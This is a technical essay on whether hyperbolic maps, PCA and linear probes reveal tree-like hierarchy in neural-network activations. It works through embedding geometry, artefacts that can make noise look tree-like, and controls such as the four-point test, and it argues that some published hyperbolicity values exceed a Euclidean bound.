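If all three are true, a hyperbolic map should show hierarchy that a flat plot hides, but this conclusion applies only to plots. According to *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), researchers using PCA either plot the first two or three components or keep 10 to 100 for further computation. A linear probe can use every coordinate, so a hierarchy that is hard to see in a plot could still be fully available to a linear method.

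### A tree that a linear probe reads perfectly

A binary tree with a root, two children, four grandchildren and eight leaves has 15 nodes and 14 links. We can place it in a flat space by giving each link its own axis, putting the root at the origin, and putting every child one unit from its parent along the axis of the link between them. Each leaf then has a 1 on the three axes of its path from the root and a 0 on the other eleven.

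Moving from one node to another takes one unit step along the axis of each link on the path. These steps are at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance equals the number of links. For example, two leaves in opposite halves of the tree are six links apart, so their straight-line distance is √6, or about 2.45. The depth of a node is the sum of its coordinates. A linear probe can therefore recover both tree distance and depth without error.

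*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) uses this construction to explain why Hewitt and Manning's structural probe works with squared distances. It also proves that no power below 2 works for every tree. A network could give each link a random direction instead of an exact axis, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to each other. If every link is a random vector of typical length 1, the squared distance between two nodes has a relative error of about √(2/d) in d dimensions (the paper prints a different formula). The error is about 4 per cent in 1,024 dimensions and 45 per cent in 10.

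Biologists use the same construction for evolutionary trees, whose links have different lengths. Layer and Rhodes (2016), in *Phylogenetic trees and Euclidean embeddings*, give each link a step equal to the square root of its length. They prove that n nodes placed this way span exactly n − 1 dimensions, and that the arrangement is unique apart from rotations, reflections and shifts. The 15 nodes therefore need 14 dimensions, and the eight leaves alone need seven, so no flat plot can preserve all the distances.

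### What PCA shows of the same tree

The symmetry of the tree makes it possible to work out the principal components exactly.

| What the component separates | Number of components | Share of variance, each |
|---|---|---|
| Left half from right half | 1 | 42.1% |
| The two branches within a half | 2 | 15.2% |
| Two sibling leaves | 4 | 4.1% |
| Shallow nodes from deep ones | 1 | 4.1% |
| Remaining directions | 6 | at most 1.9% |

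A two-dimensional plot shows the left–right split and some mixture of the two tied components that come next. If the mixture splits both halves equally, the root is at the centre of the plot, and the nodes at depths 1, 2 and 3 are 0.58, 0.95 and 1.11 away from it. The plot compresses depth but keeps the levels in order. Each pair of sibling leaves lands on a single point.

No straight axis in the plot correlates with depth, so a viewer who doesn't know which point is the root could easily overlook the depth. Together, the directions that vary only with depth hold 6.25 per cent of the variance, but the largest of them, in the fourth row of the table, has a correlation of 0.98 with depth. A linear probe that used only the first eight components, which hold 93 per cent of the variance, would predict depth almost perfectly.

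### How much room flat space has

A flat plane can't represent every tree without distorting the distances between nodes. *Low-Distortion Embeddings of Trees* (Babilon, Matoušek and colleagues, 2003) proves that every tree with n nodes and links of length 1 can be embedded in the plane with distortion of at most order √n, and that some trees require that much.

A flat drawing of a tree with one hub and 100 leaves must distort some distances. In the tree, each leaf is 1 from the hub and 2 from every other leaf. We can scale the drawing so that no distance is shorter than in the tree, and call the largest stretching factor D. The leaves are then at least 2 apart, so circles of radius 1 around them don't overlap, and they all fit inside a circle of radius D + 1 around the hub. Comparing areas gives 100 ≤ (D + 1)², so some distance in the drawing must be at least 9 times its length in the tree.

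With 100 flat dimensions, each leaf can have its own axis. The leaves are then √2 apart instead of 2, so the worst-case distortion is only 1.41. It stays the same for any number of leaves if there are enough dimensions.

Binary trees are only slightly harder to embed in flat space. *Finite metric spaces* lists results by Jiří Matoušek and Jean Bourgain showing that, with unlimited flat dimensions, the distortion needed for a tree with n nodes grows no faster than √(log log n), and that complete binary trees reach this rate. *Trees and Markov convexity* (2007) gives the rate for a binary tree of depth k as √(log k). This increases by a factor of only 1.7 between depth 10 and depth 1,000, although a binary tree of depth 1,000 would have about 10³⁰¹ nodes. The first premise is therefore a good reason to distrust a flat plot of a large tree, but only a weak reason to expect that an activation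 space with thousands of dimensions can't represent one with low distortion.

### The tree in a hyperbolic plane

Sarkar's construction shows that the second premise is also correct. It can draw the 15-node tree, with links of length 2, so that every hyperbolic distance, divided by 2, is between 87 and 100 per cent of the tree distance. The three levels below the root appear at about 0.76, 0.95 and 0.99 of the disk's radius. On a disk 1,000 pixels wide, sibling leaves are about 27 pixels apart, whereas they coincide in the PCA plot.

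This advantage depends on the shape of the tree. De Sa and colleagues show that the number of bits per coordinate must grow in proportion to the length of the longest path, but only with the logarithm of the largest number of neighbours. They conclude that hyperbolic space helps more with short, bushy hierarchies than with trees that have long chains. A taxonomy of animals is therefore a better candidate for hyperbolic space than a solution with dozens of steps and few branches.

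Sarkar's construction uses the tree's links, but a map of activations would have to use distances. If the activations are arranged like the 15-node example, their straight-line distances are the square roots of the tree distances, so a path of 16 links would have a measured length of 4. Hydra and other scaling methods would fit the 4. The researcher would have to square the measured distances first to recover the tree distances, and would need some reason to think that squaring is right for that network.

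### Trees that linear methods have found

Much of the evidence for the third premise comes from linear probes, so it is hard to use it to argue that linear probes miss hierarchy. Hewitt and Manning found whole syntax trees with one matrix. Kiho Park and colleagues found that parent and child concepts lie along orthogonal directions. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) summarize this result as a sum, where the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a vector for what is specific to corgis.

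Coenen and colleagues also drew syntax trees in two dimensions. They took activations from layer 16 of the larger BERT model, multiplied them by the structural probe's matrix, projected the result with PCA, and drew a line between each pair of words that the parse links. The pictures resembled PCA pictures of the exact construction and of the version with random directions. Pictures made with t-SNE and UMAP were harder to interpret.

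These pictures show that a flat plot can display a small tree once a linear map has selected suitable directions. The tree might not be recognizable without the parses, which were used both to train the probe and to draw the lines. The fit was also loose, since the average squared length of a link should be the same for all links but ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the grammatical relation.

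The distortion that the plane forces on a tree grows with the number of nodes. A sentence usually has a few dozen words at most, so its tree is small. The evidence for trees in activations is strongest for small trees, where the first premise matters least.

### H-probes on trees in a prompt

Dawes and colleagues looked for hierarchy in reasoning instead of grammar. Their H-probes are linear probes for two properties, the depth of a node in a tree and the distance between two nodes. In the main task, a language model receives a full binary tree drawn in text characters, with three or seven nodes labeled with random numbers. The model must write out the shortest path from one node to another, or a route through three given nodes in order. Of the 1,000 problems, 917 used the seven-node tree.

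The researchers collected the activation of each node label in the model's final answer at every layer. They reduced these activations to 10 principal components, which kept about 90 per cent of the variance in most layers. They then trained a matrix to map the components to between two and five dimensions, so that the unsquared straight-line distance between two nodes would match the number of links between them. To predict depth, they used ridge regression, a standard linear method that discourages large weights. They trained both probes on half of the answers and tested them on the other half.

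The table covers three models trained for long chains of reasoning (R1-Distill) and three ordinary chat models (Qwen1.5). The distance error is the mean squared error in links. Each probe figure comes from the layer with the best test result, so it is somewhat optimistic.

| Model | Paths fully correct | Distance error, 2 dimensions | Distance error, 5 dimensions | Correlation with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
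| R1-Distill 1.5B | 22.7% | 1.30 | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 70.5% | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill 14B | 88.5% | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 2.5% | 1.37 | 1.30 | 0.21 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 7.1% | 1.44 | 1.34 | 0.30 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 17.9% | 1.35 | 1.25 | 0.34 |

In the largest reasoning model, the typical distance error is 0.63 links, and a probe with two Euclidean dimensions is almost as accurate as one with five. For trees this small, saving dimensions is therefore a weak argument for hyperbolic space. Within the reasoning models, the probes were also more accurate on answers that were fully correct. The correlation for depth is about 0.4, which accounts for only 16 per cent of its variation, although Dawes and colleagues describe depth as well reconstructed too.

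The probes generalized in several tests. Retraining them on five separate parts of the data produced very similar directions each time. Probes trained on the small trees also worked on trees of depth 3 and 4, some with missing branches. The correlation with distance stayed high in the middle and later layers, but the correlation with depth was only 0.2 to 0.3. Dawes and colleagues suggest that distance can be read from the relation between nearby nodes, whereas depth requires a stable reference to the root.

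Each label's position in the answer may be a simpler explanation for part of this result. Along a shortest path, the number of links between two nodes equals the number of places between them in the answer. In half of the problems, a probe could therefore predict every distance from position alone, without any representation of the tree. The same shortcut works for distances in deeper trees but gives little help with depth. The study's baseline, which shuffles the tree's nodes, would not reveal whether a probe uses this shortcut. Routes through three nodes are a better test because they can double back. Scoring pairs of nodes on either side of a turn separately would help show whether the probe relies on position.

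### Removing the directions

Dawes and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions by removing them. They combined the five distance dimensions and the depth direction into a six-dimensional subspace, subtracted each activation's projection onto it at one layer, and had the model retry only the problems it had originally solved.

In the largest reasoning model, removing the probe's directions reduced accuracy about as much as removing the first six principal components of the activations from the whole chain of reasoning, and slightly less than removing the first six components of the node activations themselves. Both the probe's directions and the directions that PCA finds without labels therefore matter for the task. One would not expect this if PCA overlooked the important structure.

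PCA discarded some of the hierarchy. Keeping 50 components instead of 10 improved the probes substantially, so part of the signal lay in directions with less variance. Removing the directions found with 50 components had a smaller effect on the model's output, which suggests that the model relied less on the additional signal.

### Weaker results on mathematics

The same probes found less in solutions to GSM8K word problems, 400 from each of the two 14B models. Another language model judged which earlier steps each step depended on, and the researchers averaged the activations over the words in each step.

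| Model | Correlation with distance | Correlation with depth | Accuracy lost, distance directions removed | Accuracy lost, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 14B | 0.29 | 0.49 | 5.5 points | 2.7 points |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.26 | 0.52 | 33.8 points | 6.2 points |

The chat model's larger losses don't mean it represents hierarchy more strongly. It also lost more accuracy when random directions were removed, and Dawes and colleagues conclude that its computation is more fragile.

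On HiBench, a set of tasks about explicit hierarchies, the correlation was 0.91 for depth but only 0.37 for distance. On the task of finding the common ancestor of two nodes, 52 per cent of the originally correct answers stayed correct after the probe's directions were removed, compared with 73 per cent after random directions were removed. But enough wrong answers became right that overall accuracy did not change.

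The low correlations with distance may be due to the labels rather than to linear probes missing a curved hierarchy. The labels depend on a model's judgement, and a step that uses several earlier results has several parents, so the dependencies often do not form a tree. A hyperbolic probe would have no obvious advantage on such a graph. Dawes and colleagues mention that hyperbolic probes needed longer training and were more sensitive to their settings, but they report no scores for them.

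### When variance hides a feature

PCA can overlook important information for a reason unrelated to curvature. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a small network that learned two independent yes-or-no tasks from the same inputs. One task depended on the inputs linearly and the other in a more complicated way. In the layer before the output, the feature for the linear task accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the feature for the other task about 5 per cent, although the output layer had to do the same kind of computation with each.

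The more easy features a network learns, the lower the hard feature ranks among the principal components. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), the hard feature appeared in the fifth component when the network had also learned three easy features, and in the sixth when it had learned four. A plot of the first two components would not show the hard feature, even though the network had learned it.

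Hyperbolic maps built from pairwise distances also have this problem. The average squared distance between two random points is twice the total variance, so a feature with 5 per cent of the variance contributes only 5 per cent of the average squared distance.

Suppose that the activations contain two copies of the 15-node tree, and that an unrelated yes-or-no feature puts the copies 10 units apart. The tree then accounts for only 6 per cent of the variance. PCA would show two clumps, and hyperbolic scaling would also mainly separate them. Methods based on near neighbours, such as t-SNE and Poincaré maps, could still show a tree within each clump. A linear probe would give the unrelated axis a weight of zero, but it needs labels for the property it is meant to find.

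### What hyperbolic methods can still offer

A supporter of hyperbolic methods can accept all this and still object that using 14 dimensions for 15 nodes is inefficient. The Poincaré probe and HyperGuide's map lend this objection some support, since both did better than flat versions with the same number of dimensions. However, the flat versions still recovered most of the structure, so these results suggest that hyperbolic space represents the hierarchy more compactly, but they don't show that linear probes miss it.

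Hyperbolic space can also reproduce tree distances directly, without squaring. On a balanced tree with 40 nodes, De Sa and colleagues found an average distortion of 0.50 for classical flat scaling and 0.08 for the hyperbolic method, h-MDS. Each figure is the method's best over several dimensions, so they do not compare the methods at the same dimension. Both methods identified every node's neighbours perfectly. The flat method's distortion was high because it had to match the path lengths themselves. If it were given the square roots of the path lengths instead, as Layer and Rhodes describe, it would reproduce this tree exactly in 39 dimensions once the resulting distances were squared.

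Avoiding the square makes the numbers easier to interpret, but it helps less with reading a picture, because the Poincaré disk distorts distances too.

A hyperbolic map is therefore easiest to justify as a two-dimensional picture of a tree with many branches, where a flat plot has to put distant nodes close together. The evidence for this comes mainly from known trees and biological data. The studies of language models compared probe scores and did not test how well people could recognize a hierarchy in flat and hyperbolic pictures of the same activations. De Bodt and colleagues recommend using two-dimensional plots to generate hypotheses and testing them by other means. A hyperbolic map could be useful in this way if it suggested a grouping that nobody had labeled, and a linear probe trained on that grouping then found it in new activations.

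## How a hyperbolic picture can show a tree that is not there

A plot is a useful source of hypotheses only if it doesn't suggest the same one for all data. De Bodt and colleagues warn that a misleading visual impression can be hard to overcome because people believe what they see. In a hyperbolic plot, the geometry, the choice of centre or the training loss can produce a sparse middle and a crowded edge, which look like a root and its leaves even when the data has no hierarchy.

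### Most of the room is near the rim

A hyperbolic disk of radius r has area 2π(cosh r − 1). If we scatter points evenly by area over a disk of radius 6, only about 4.5 per cent of them lie within radius 3, compared with 25 per cent in a flat disk. The hyperbolic share is (cosh 3 − 1)/(cosh 6 − 1) = 9.07/200.7. The other 95.5 per cent appear more than 0.905 of the way from the centre of the unit disk to its edge.

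| Hyperbolic radius | Drawn distance from centre | Share of points, hyperbolic disk | Share of points, flat disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0 to 0.905 | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| 3 to 4 | 0.905 to 0.964 | 8.6% | 19.4% |
| 4 to 5 | 0.964 to 0.987 | 23.4% | 25.0% |
| 5 to 6 | 0.987 to 0.995 | 63.5% | 30.6% |

When points are scattered evenly at random over a hyperbolic disc, each ring from radius 3 outwards holds about 2.7 times as many points as the ring inside it. The levels of a tree grow at the same rate if its nodes average 2.7 children. The random scatter therefore looks like a tree, with many leaves around a sparse core.

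Density alone doesn't make a hierarchy, because each outer point must also belong to a particular inner one. But we can supply such links for any set of points with different radii by joining each point to the nearest point that is closer to the centre. Every point except the innermost then has exactly one parent, so the result is a tree. A viewer who follows an outer group inwards to the nearest point does much the same by eye.

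Distances measured in the picture can't show whether the data has a tree structure, because hyperbolic space itself makes distances tree-like. *Tree! I am no Tree! I am a Low Dimensional Hyperbolic Embedding* (Sonthalia and Gilbert, 2020) gives a bound of about 0.88 on the four-point delta in hyperbolic space. In a disk of radius 6, two points can be 12 apart, so the delta of any four points is at most about 7 per cent of the disk's diameter. Sonthalia and Gilbert also sampled 100 random points from hyperbolic spaces and fitted trees to their distances, using TreeRep and an older method, neighbour joining. With both methods, the fit improved as the points spread further out and as the number of dimensions increased, although no tree had generated the points. A test for tree structure therefore has to use the distances among the original activations.

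Optimizers don't scatter points evenly, and how close the points come to the rim depends partly on the kernel. An even scatter is still a useful baseline, because it looks the same as a picture whose only tree-like feature is a dense rim.

### Noise has the distances of a star

Suppose activations were pure noise, with 768 coordinates drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The squared distance between two such points is a sum of 768 independent terms that average 2 each, so the distance is close to √1,536, or 39.2. Most of the variation in the terms averages out, so the standard deviation of the distance is only about 1.

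If points are all equally far apart, a star, which is a tree with one hub, can reproduce their distances exactly. The distances in the noise are nearly equal, so a star with spokes of length 19.6 fits them with an average error of about 2 per cent. For comparison, h-MDS had an average distortion of 4 per cent on a real evolutionary tree in tests by De Sa and colleagues.

Noise also looks tree-like on the four-point test. For four noise points, each of the three sums is about 78.4. Every point contributes to all three sums, so they share some of their variation, and the rest behaves like three independent normal variables with standard deviation 1. The gap between the largest and the middle of three such variables averages 0.85, so the average delta is about 0.42. Among 100 noise points the largest distance is roughly 43, so the delta is about 1 per cent of the diameter. The corners of a square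 give 29 per cent, the highest value possible with straight-line distances. Some researchers report the largest delta in a sample instead of the average. Over 2,000 random foursomes, this would be about 2, or 5 per cent of the diameter, which is still low.

The average delta of noise stays near 0.42 for any large number of coordinates, while the distances keep growing.

| Independent coordinates | Typical distance | Average delta as a share of typical distance |
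|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 10% |
| 100 | 14.1 | 3% |
| 768 | 39.2 | 1.1% |
| 4,096 | 90.5 | 0.5% |

Wider layers alone can therefore make a model seem more tree-like. Real activations are not independent noise, and their variance is often concentrated in fewer directions. If the variance were equivalent to 10 equal directions, the first row would apply. The effect would be weaker, but the delta would still be far below that of a square.

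*Hyperbolicity, slimness, and minsize, on average* (Gilbert and Yim, 2024) describes the limit of this effect. If the noise is scaled so that distances stay near √2, the delta goes to zero as the number of dimensions grows, even though the space is flat. Gilbert and Yim warn that someone who computed a small delta from such data might wrongly conclude that the points came from a hyperbolic space. Three noise points form a nearly equilateral triangle with sides of 39.2, and the midpoints of its sides are 19.6 apart, whereas in a tree the three corresponding points would coincide at the junction. The four-point test does not detect this difference because it uses only the distances between data points, not the paths between them. They also find the same mismatch in random graphs whose nodes all have the same number of links, at least three. As the graph grows, the average delta hardly increases,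 while typical triangles get steadily fatter.

Yang and colleagues judge activations by their relative delta. They include a control with a randomly initialized network, for one architecture and two kinds of prompt, but they don't compare their results with Gaussian noise. Many of their published ratios also exceed 29 per cent, which their formula cannot produce for straight-line distances. Until someone explains this discrepancy, their ratios can't be compared with the figures for noise.

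The relative delta is as sensitive to outliers as to gaps between layers. Moving just one noise point to a distance of 400 from the others would lower the relative delta roughly tenfold. *Computational Tools for Evaluating Phylogenetic and Hierarchical Clustering Trees* (2010) describes dividing by the largest distance as one choice among several. It adds that nothing was then known about the statistical distribution of the delta, which a researcher would need to decide how low a value must be to count as evidence.

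Noise arguably passes the test fairly, because it resembles a star, which is a real tree. Chatterjee and Sloman prove in *Average Gromov hyperbolicity and the Parisi ansatz* (2019) that if the average delta is small enough, the data are close to some tree. A claim of hierarchy, however, means that some items form a group within a larger group, and a star has only a hub, with no such intermediate levels.

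The same three sums can measure internal branching. In a tree, half the difference between the smallest sum and either of the larger two is the length of the internal link that separates one pair from the other. For the four leaves of the animal tree, this length is (8 − 4)/2 = 2, half the largest distance. For noise, using the average of the two larger sums, it is about 0.6, or 1.5 per cent of the diameter. This is hardly more than the delta, so any internal links in a tree fitted to noise are random variation.

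### What a hyperbolic map does with noise

Comparing the fit with that of a flat plane does not solve the problem, because a star also fits better in the hyperbolic plane. If 100 points are spaced evenly on a hyperbolic circle of radius 10, the distances between them range from 13.1 to 20, so the largest distance is only 1.5 times the smallest. On a flat circle, the largest distance is 32 times the smallest.

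In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) give a more general reason why flat plots fail here. The number of dimensions needed to keep the hub of a star near its leaves and the leaves apart from each other grows with the logarithm of the number of leaves. They measure dimension by how many balls of half the radius are needed to cover a ball. In a flat plane this number is fixed, but in the hyperbolic plane it grows without limit as the balls get larger, so the bound does not rule out a hyperbolic picture. A hyperbolic picture can therefore fit better just because the distances are nearly equal.

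Suppose that hydra is given many points that are all at distance 4 from one another after rescaling. Every off-diagonal entry of its matrix is then cosh 4 = 27.3, and the leading eigenvector has equal entries. Each point gets a radius r with cosh r ≈ √27.3, so r is about 2.34 and the point appears 0.82 of the way from the centre to the rim. The remaining eigenvalues are all equal. In real noise, small differences between the distances separate these eigenvalues and so determine the angles. The picture would show a ring of apparent leaves around an empty centre, and points at similar angles would have almost nothing in common.

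### Any point can be the centre

An isometry can move any point to the centre of the disk, so a viewer who takes the central point for the root may be wrong. Three points on a line through the centre, at positions −2, 0 and 2 in hyperbolic distance, appear in the disk at −0.762, 0 and 0.762. Shifting them along the line by 2 makes them appear at 0, 0.762 and 0.964, with all three hyperbolic distances between them unchanged. The first picture looks like a parent with two children, and the second looks like a chain starting from one end.

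A loss based only on distances cannot distinguish between these pictures, so the result may depend on the starting arrangement. *Randomized HyperSteiner* (2025), which presents an algorithm for connecting points in hyperbolic space with short networks, says that hyperbolic embeddings typically start with points concentrated near the origin. An item that the optimizer rarely moves can therefore stay near the origin and look like a root.

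Putting the Fréchet mean at the centre makes the picture reproducible, but the mean depends on the sample. Suppose the data contain eight points at position 2, one at 0 and one at −2, so the mean is at 1.4. After recentring, the eight points appear 0.29 from the centre and the point from position 0 appears 0.60 from it. Collecting more examples of one leaf has moved that leaf closer to the centre than the point midway between the two ends. With activations, this could happen because one word or type of problem is common in the prompts.

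Choosing the root from prior knowledge, as in some of the Poincaré maps, avoids this problem. The order of the other points is then informative only if the radius represents what the researcher thinks it does.

### Other things that look like depth

Some maps do fix the centre. The exponential map makes hyperbolic radius proportional to a vector's norm, or length, and CO-SNE's norm loss roughly preserves the order of the norms. But a vector's norm can reflect many things besides depth in a tree.

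Word frequency is one of them. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that frequent tokens have much smaller embedding norms than rare ones. (A token's embedding is the vector that the model looks up before its first layer.) General words are often more frequent than specific ones, so frequency alone could put "animal" closer to the centre than "corgi". Frequency and the taxonomy give opposite orders for "dog" and "mammal", since "dog" is much more common but lies below "mammal" in the taxonomy. Even if frequency is a legitimate sign of generality, a picture that reflects only frequency would reveal little about how the network represents the taxonomy, because a simple word count would give the same order. These findings concern embeddings, and frequency may affect the activations of later layers differently.

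A token's position in the prompt can affect the picture even more. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) shows tokens with unusually high norms, most consistently the first token, in models from the LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Phi3 and Qwen2 series. Suppose the first token's activation is 100 times as long as the others, and a researcher shrinks them all by the same factor so that the first lands at hyperbolic radius 6. The others then have a radius of 0.06 and appear within 0.03 of the centre. The map would show one very deep leaf and a dense clump at the root, whatever the text was about.

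Confidence can also determine the radius. One variant of the entropy probe in *Hesitation Has a Geometry* ranks activations by their distance from the centre. It orders 82 to 89 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, with confident activations closer to the centre. The loss determines this direction. Swapping the two activations in the ranking term would train a probe to put the uncertain ones near the centre, and there is no obvious reason it would work less well. Someone who saw only the picture might mistake the confident tokens for general concepts and the uncertain ones for specific concepts.

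### How a probe can build the order it reports

A probe can produce a tree from noise if the noise vectors have enough coordinates. A hundred noise vectors with 768 coordinates are almost certainly linearly independent, so for any 100 targets we choose, some matrix maps the vectors to them. We can draw an arbitrary 100-node tree in the disk with Sarkar's construction and assign each noise vector to a node at random. We then convert the node positions into flat vectors by reversing the exponential map, and solve for the matrix. A probe that applies this matrix and then the exponential map places each noise vector exactly on its assigned node.

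Testing on new data exposes this trick, because new noise vectors would not land where the tree requires. Success on new data rules out memorization, but a probe for depth could still order new items correctly by using frequency, position or another property that happens to vary with the labels. Training a whole network with a hierarchical loss can also impose the order, as it did for the picture in *H²EM*.

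Such a loss can also reach a low value without producing a hierarchy. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (Kim, Kim and Jang, 2026) examines seven released models from the MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP families, which place images and text in a shared hyperbolic space. The models are designed to put general concepts near the origin and more specific ones further out, inside cones that start at the general concepts.

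Kim and colleagues first checked how much curvature the models use. This depends on u = √c·ρ, where −c is the curvature and ρ is the length of a point's coordinates along the hyperboloid. The largest value for images was 0.37, where a circle's circumference is about 2 per cent longer than that of a flat circle with the same radius. The difference reaches 10 per cent at u = 0.84. The models' features therefore lie in an almost flat region, and a picture that spread them over the whole disk would be misleading.

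The cones were also less informative than their low error rates suggest. A cone's half-width is arcsin(2K/u), where K is a constant and u is a value for the general concept. If 2K/u is 0.5, the half-width is 30 degrees. Reducing the curvature c to a quarter of its value halves u, and the half-width becomes 90 degrees, so the cone covers half the space around the point. Training can therefore satisfy the cone loss by lowering the curvature, without ordering any concepts. Kim and colleagues found cones at or near this maximum width. In the training runs they analysed, the cone loss was the strongest influence lowering the curvature, though the curvature also fell when they removed that loss.

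To test the radius, Kim and colleagues counted how often the more specific item in a pair was further from the origin, and compared true pairs with shuffled ones. The shuffling matters because one type of item may be closer to the origin overall. If all captions were closer than all images, for instance, even a caption and an unrelated image would be in the "right" order. They detected no order specific to the true pairs in any released model. The largest difference from the shuffled pairs was about 5 percentage points, but a difference would have to be about 13.5 points for the test to detect it 80 per cent of the time. They could therefore have missed a weaker hierarchy, and they did find small radial signals in some other tests.

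### Experiments on data without a hierarchy

No published work seems to have tested Poincaré maps, hyperbolic t-SNE or CO-SNE on pure noise. The claim that these methods would draw a convincing tree from noise therefore rests on geometry, and their loss functions could change the result. The closest evidence on neural data is Xia's pictures of MNIST, which has no clear hierarchy. This evidence is indirect because the digits, unlike noise, form real clusters.

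Two hyperbolic layouts can match the same network about equally well but differ greatly in how hierarchical they look. *Symmetry-driven embedding of networks in hyperbolic space* (2024) introduces BIGUE, which samples many plausible layouts, and compares it with Mercator, which returns a single one. Both methods reproduced the density and clustering of the real networks, but Mercator's coordinates gave a higher score for hierarchy on every network except one of macaque neurons, usually by a large margin. The paper suggests that the networks may be less hierarchical than they look in Mercator's layout alone. The comparison can't show which method is more accurate, because nobody knows the true level of hierarchy in these networks.

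## Controls that separate found structure from imposed structure

When the true hierarchy in a set of activations is unknown, researchers can run their procedure on data with a known answer, or change one factor and check whether the apparent hierarchy remains. Each control rules out a particular explanation for that hierarchy, such as the curvature of the map, the capacity of the probe or the number of coordinates. The four-point test should come first because it uses only the distances among the activations, before any map or probe has changed them.

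### The four-point test

Call the three paired distance sums for four activations S₁ ≤ S₂ ≤ S₃. The four-point delta, half the gap between the two largest, is then

δ = (S₃ − S₂)/2.

Researchers usually divide it by the diameter, the largest distance in the data.

The result can change tenfold depending on whether one takes the mean or the maximum over many groups of four points. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the test to distances between the outputs of different models, and reports a mean of 0.015 of the diameter but a maximum of 0.12 to 0.16. According to *Characterizing Hyperbolicity in Graphs* (2026), the maximum over a bounded dataset depends mainly on the dataset's diameter, so one should also consider the diameter of each group. This would also limit the effect of outliers, because one extreme token among 100 belongs to only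 4 per cent of the groups but increases the overall diameter by which every group's result is divided.

Some researchers, including Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2019) in *Hyperbolic Image Embeddings*, divide 2δ rather than δ by the diameter. Khrulkov and colleagues first tested this score on shapes with known geometry. A random tree scored 0, points from the Poincaré disk 0.18, and points from a sphere 0.97. The features of ordinary image networks, compared by straight-line distance, scored between 0.17 and 0.26, which they interpret as highly hyperbolic because the values are much closer to 0 than to 1. But straight-line distances cannot score above 0.586 on this scale, and 1,000 points of pure noise with 512 coordinates would score roughly 0.2. ResNet34, one of the networks tested, also produces features with 512 coordinates, and it scored 0.21 to 0.26.

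A different ratio avoids this problem. *Distributions of metric n-point invariants and applications to molecular evolution* (2026) describes the δ-plot, a histogram of the score (S₃ − S₂)/(S₃ − S₁) across foursomes. The four leaves of the animal tree score 0, and the corners of a square score 1. For high-dimensional noise, the three sums differ only by chance, so the score averages about 0.5, however small delta is relative to the diameter. Many scores near 0 are therefore much better evidence of a branching tree than a small delta is.

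### The hyperbolicity atlas

The largest application of the four-point test to language models is the atlas that Yang and colleagues published in September 2026. It covers ten open-weight models, four with 1.5 billion parameters and six with 7 or 8 billion. Each model received the same 2,748 prompts: 500 mathematics problems, 164 programming tasks, 1,267 sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, and 817 questions that test truthfulness. For every prompt and layer, they sampled 2,000 sets of four tokens, computed delta from straight-line distances and divided it by the largest distance, which gave 818,904 measurements. They excluded the models' answers from the main analysis so that differences in the answers' length or correctness would not affect it.

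Their main finding concerns depth. The table gives the medians for Qwen2.5-7B-Base, where a lower value should mean a more tree-like layer.

| Prompts | Embedding layer | Middle layers | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.860 | 0.996 | 0.549 |
| Programming | 0.905 | 0.995 | 0.676 |
| Pronouns | 0.895 | 0.995 | 0.648 |
| Truthfulness | 0.310 | 0.996 | 0.604 |

In every combination of model and prompt type, the final layer had a lower median than the middle layers. Yang and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent many competing relations at once, and that the final layers compress them into the information needed to predict the next token. They also found that model size had little effect and that specialization had more. On programming prompts, the code-trained version of the model had a final-layer median of 0.438.

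### Why the values cannot be right as stated

For four points in Euclidean space, delta is at most (2 − √2)/2 (about 0.293) times the diameter D. To prove this, let p and q be the two distances in the largest sum, with p ≥ q, so that S₃ = p + q.

1. Two detours connect the endpoints of p, one through each of the remaining points. Together they use each of the other four distances once, so their total length is S₁ + S₂. By the triangle inequality, each detour is at least as long as p. Hence 2p ≤ S₁ + S₂ ≤ 2S₂, which gives S₂ ≥ p. The gap S₃ − S₂ is therefore at most q.
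2. Ptolemy's inequality holds for any four points in Euclidean space. Here it means that pq is at most the product of the two distances in S₁ plus the product of the two in S₂. The product of two numbers is never more than the square of half their sum, so pq ≤ S₁²/4 + S₂²/4 ≤ S₂²/2. Hence S₂ ≥ √(2pq).
3. If q is at most p/2, step 1 limits the gap to D/2. If q is larger, step 2 limits the gap to p + q − √(2pq). This expression increases with q and reaches (2 − √2)p when q = p.

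In both cases the gap is at most (2 − √2)D, so delta, which is half the gap, is at most (1 − √2/2)D. The corners of a square reach this limit. The limit also applies to the average and maximum delta of a whole sample, because the sample's diameter is at least as large as that of any four points in it.

The middle-layer medians are more than three times this limit. The final-layer medians, which range from 0.405 to 0.694 across the larger models, also exceed it, as does the lowest quartile in any of the atlas's tables, 0.296. Doubling delta would raise the limit only to 0.586. A different distance measure wouldn't explain the plateau either, because step 1 alone keeps delta at or below half the diameter in any metric, as *On the Hyperbolicity of Small-World and Tree-Like Random Graphs* (2012) notes. In one of the atlas's robustness checks, which scaled all activations to the same length, the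 code model scored 0.308 lower than the base model, a difference larger than the whole possible range.

A different definition of delta might explain the numbers. *Euclidean Crowding-Driven Adaptive Euclidean-Hyperbolic Graph Learning* (2026) uses the gap between the largest and smallest sums. Half of that gap can equal the diameter, for example when two tight pairs of points are far apart. In a tree, half the gap is the length of the internal link between the pairs. If the atlas used this definition by mistake, its high values could come from a strongly branching tree, and the atlas's conclusion about middle and final layers might be backwards.

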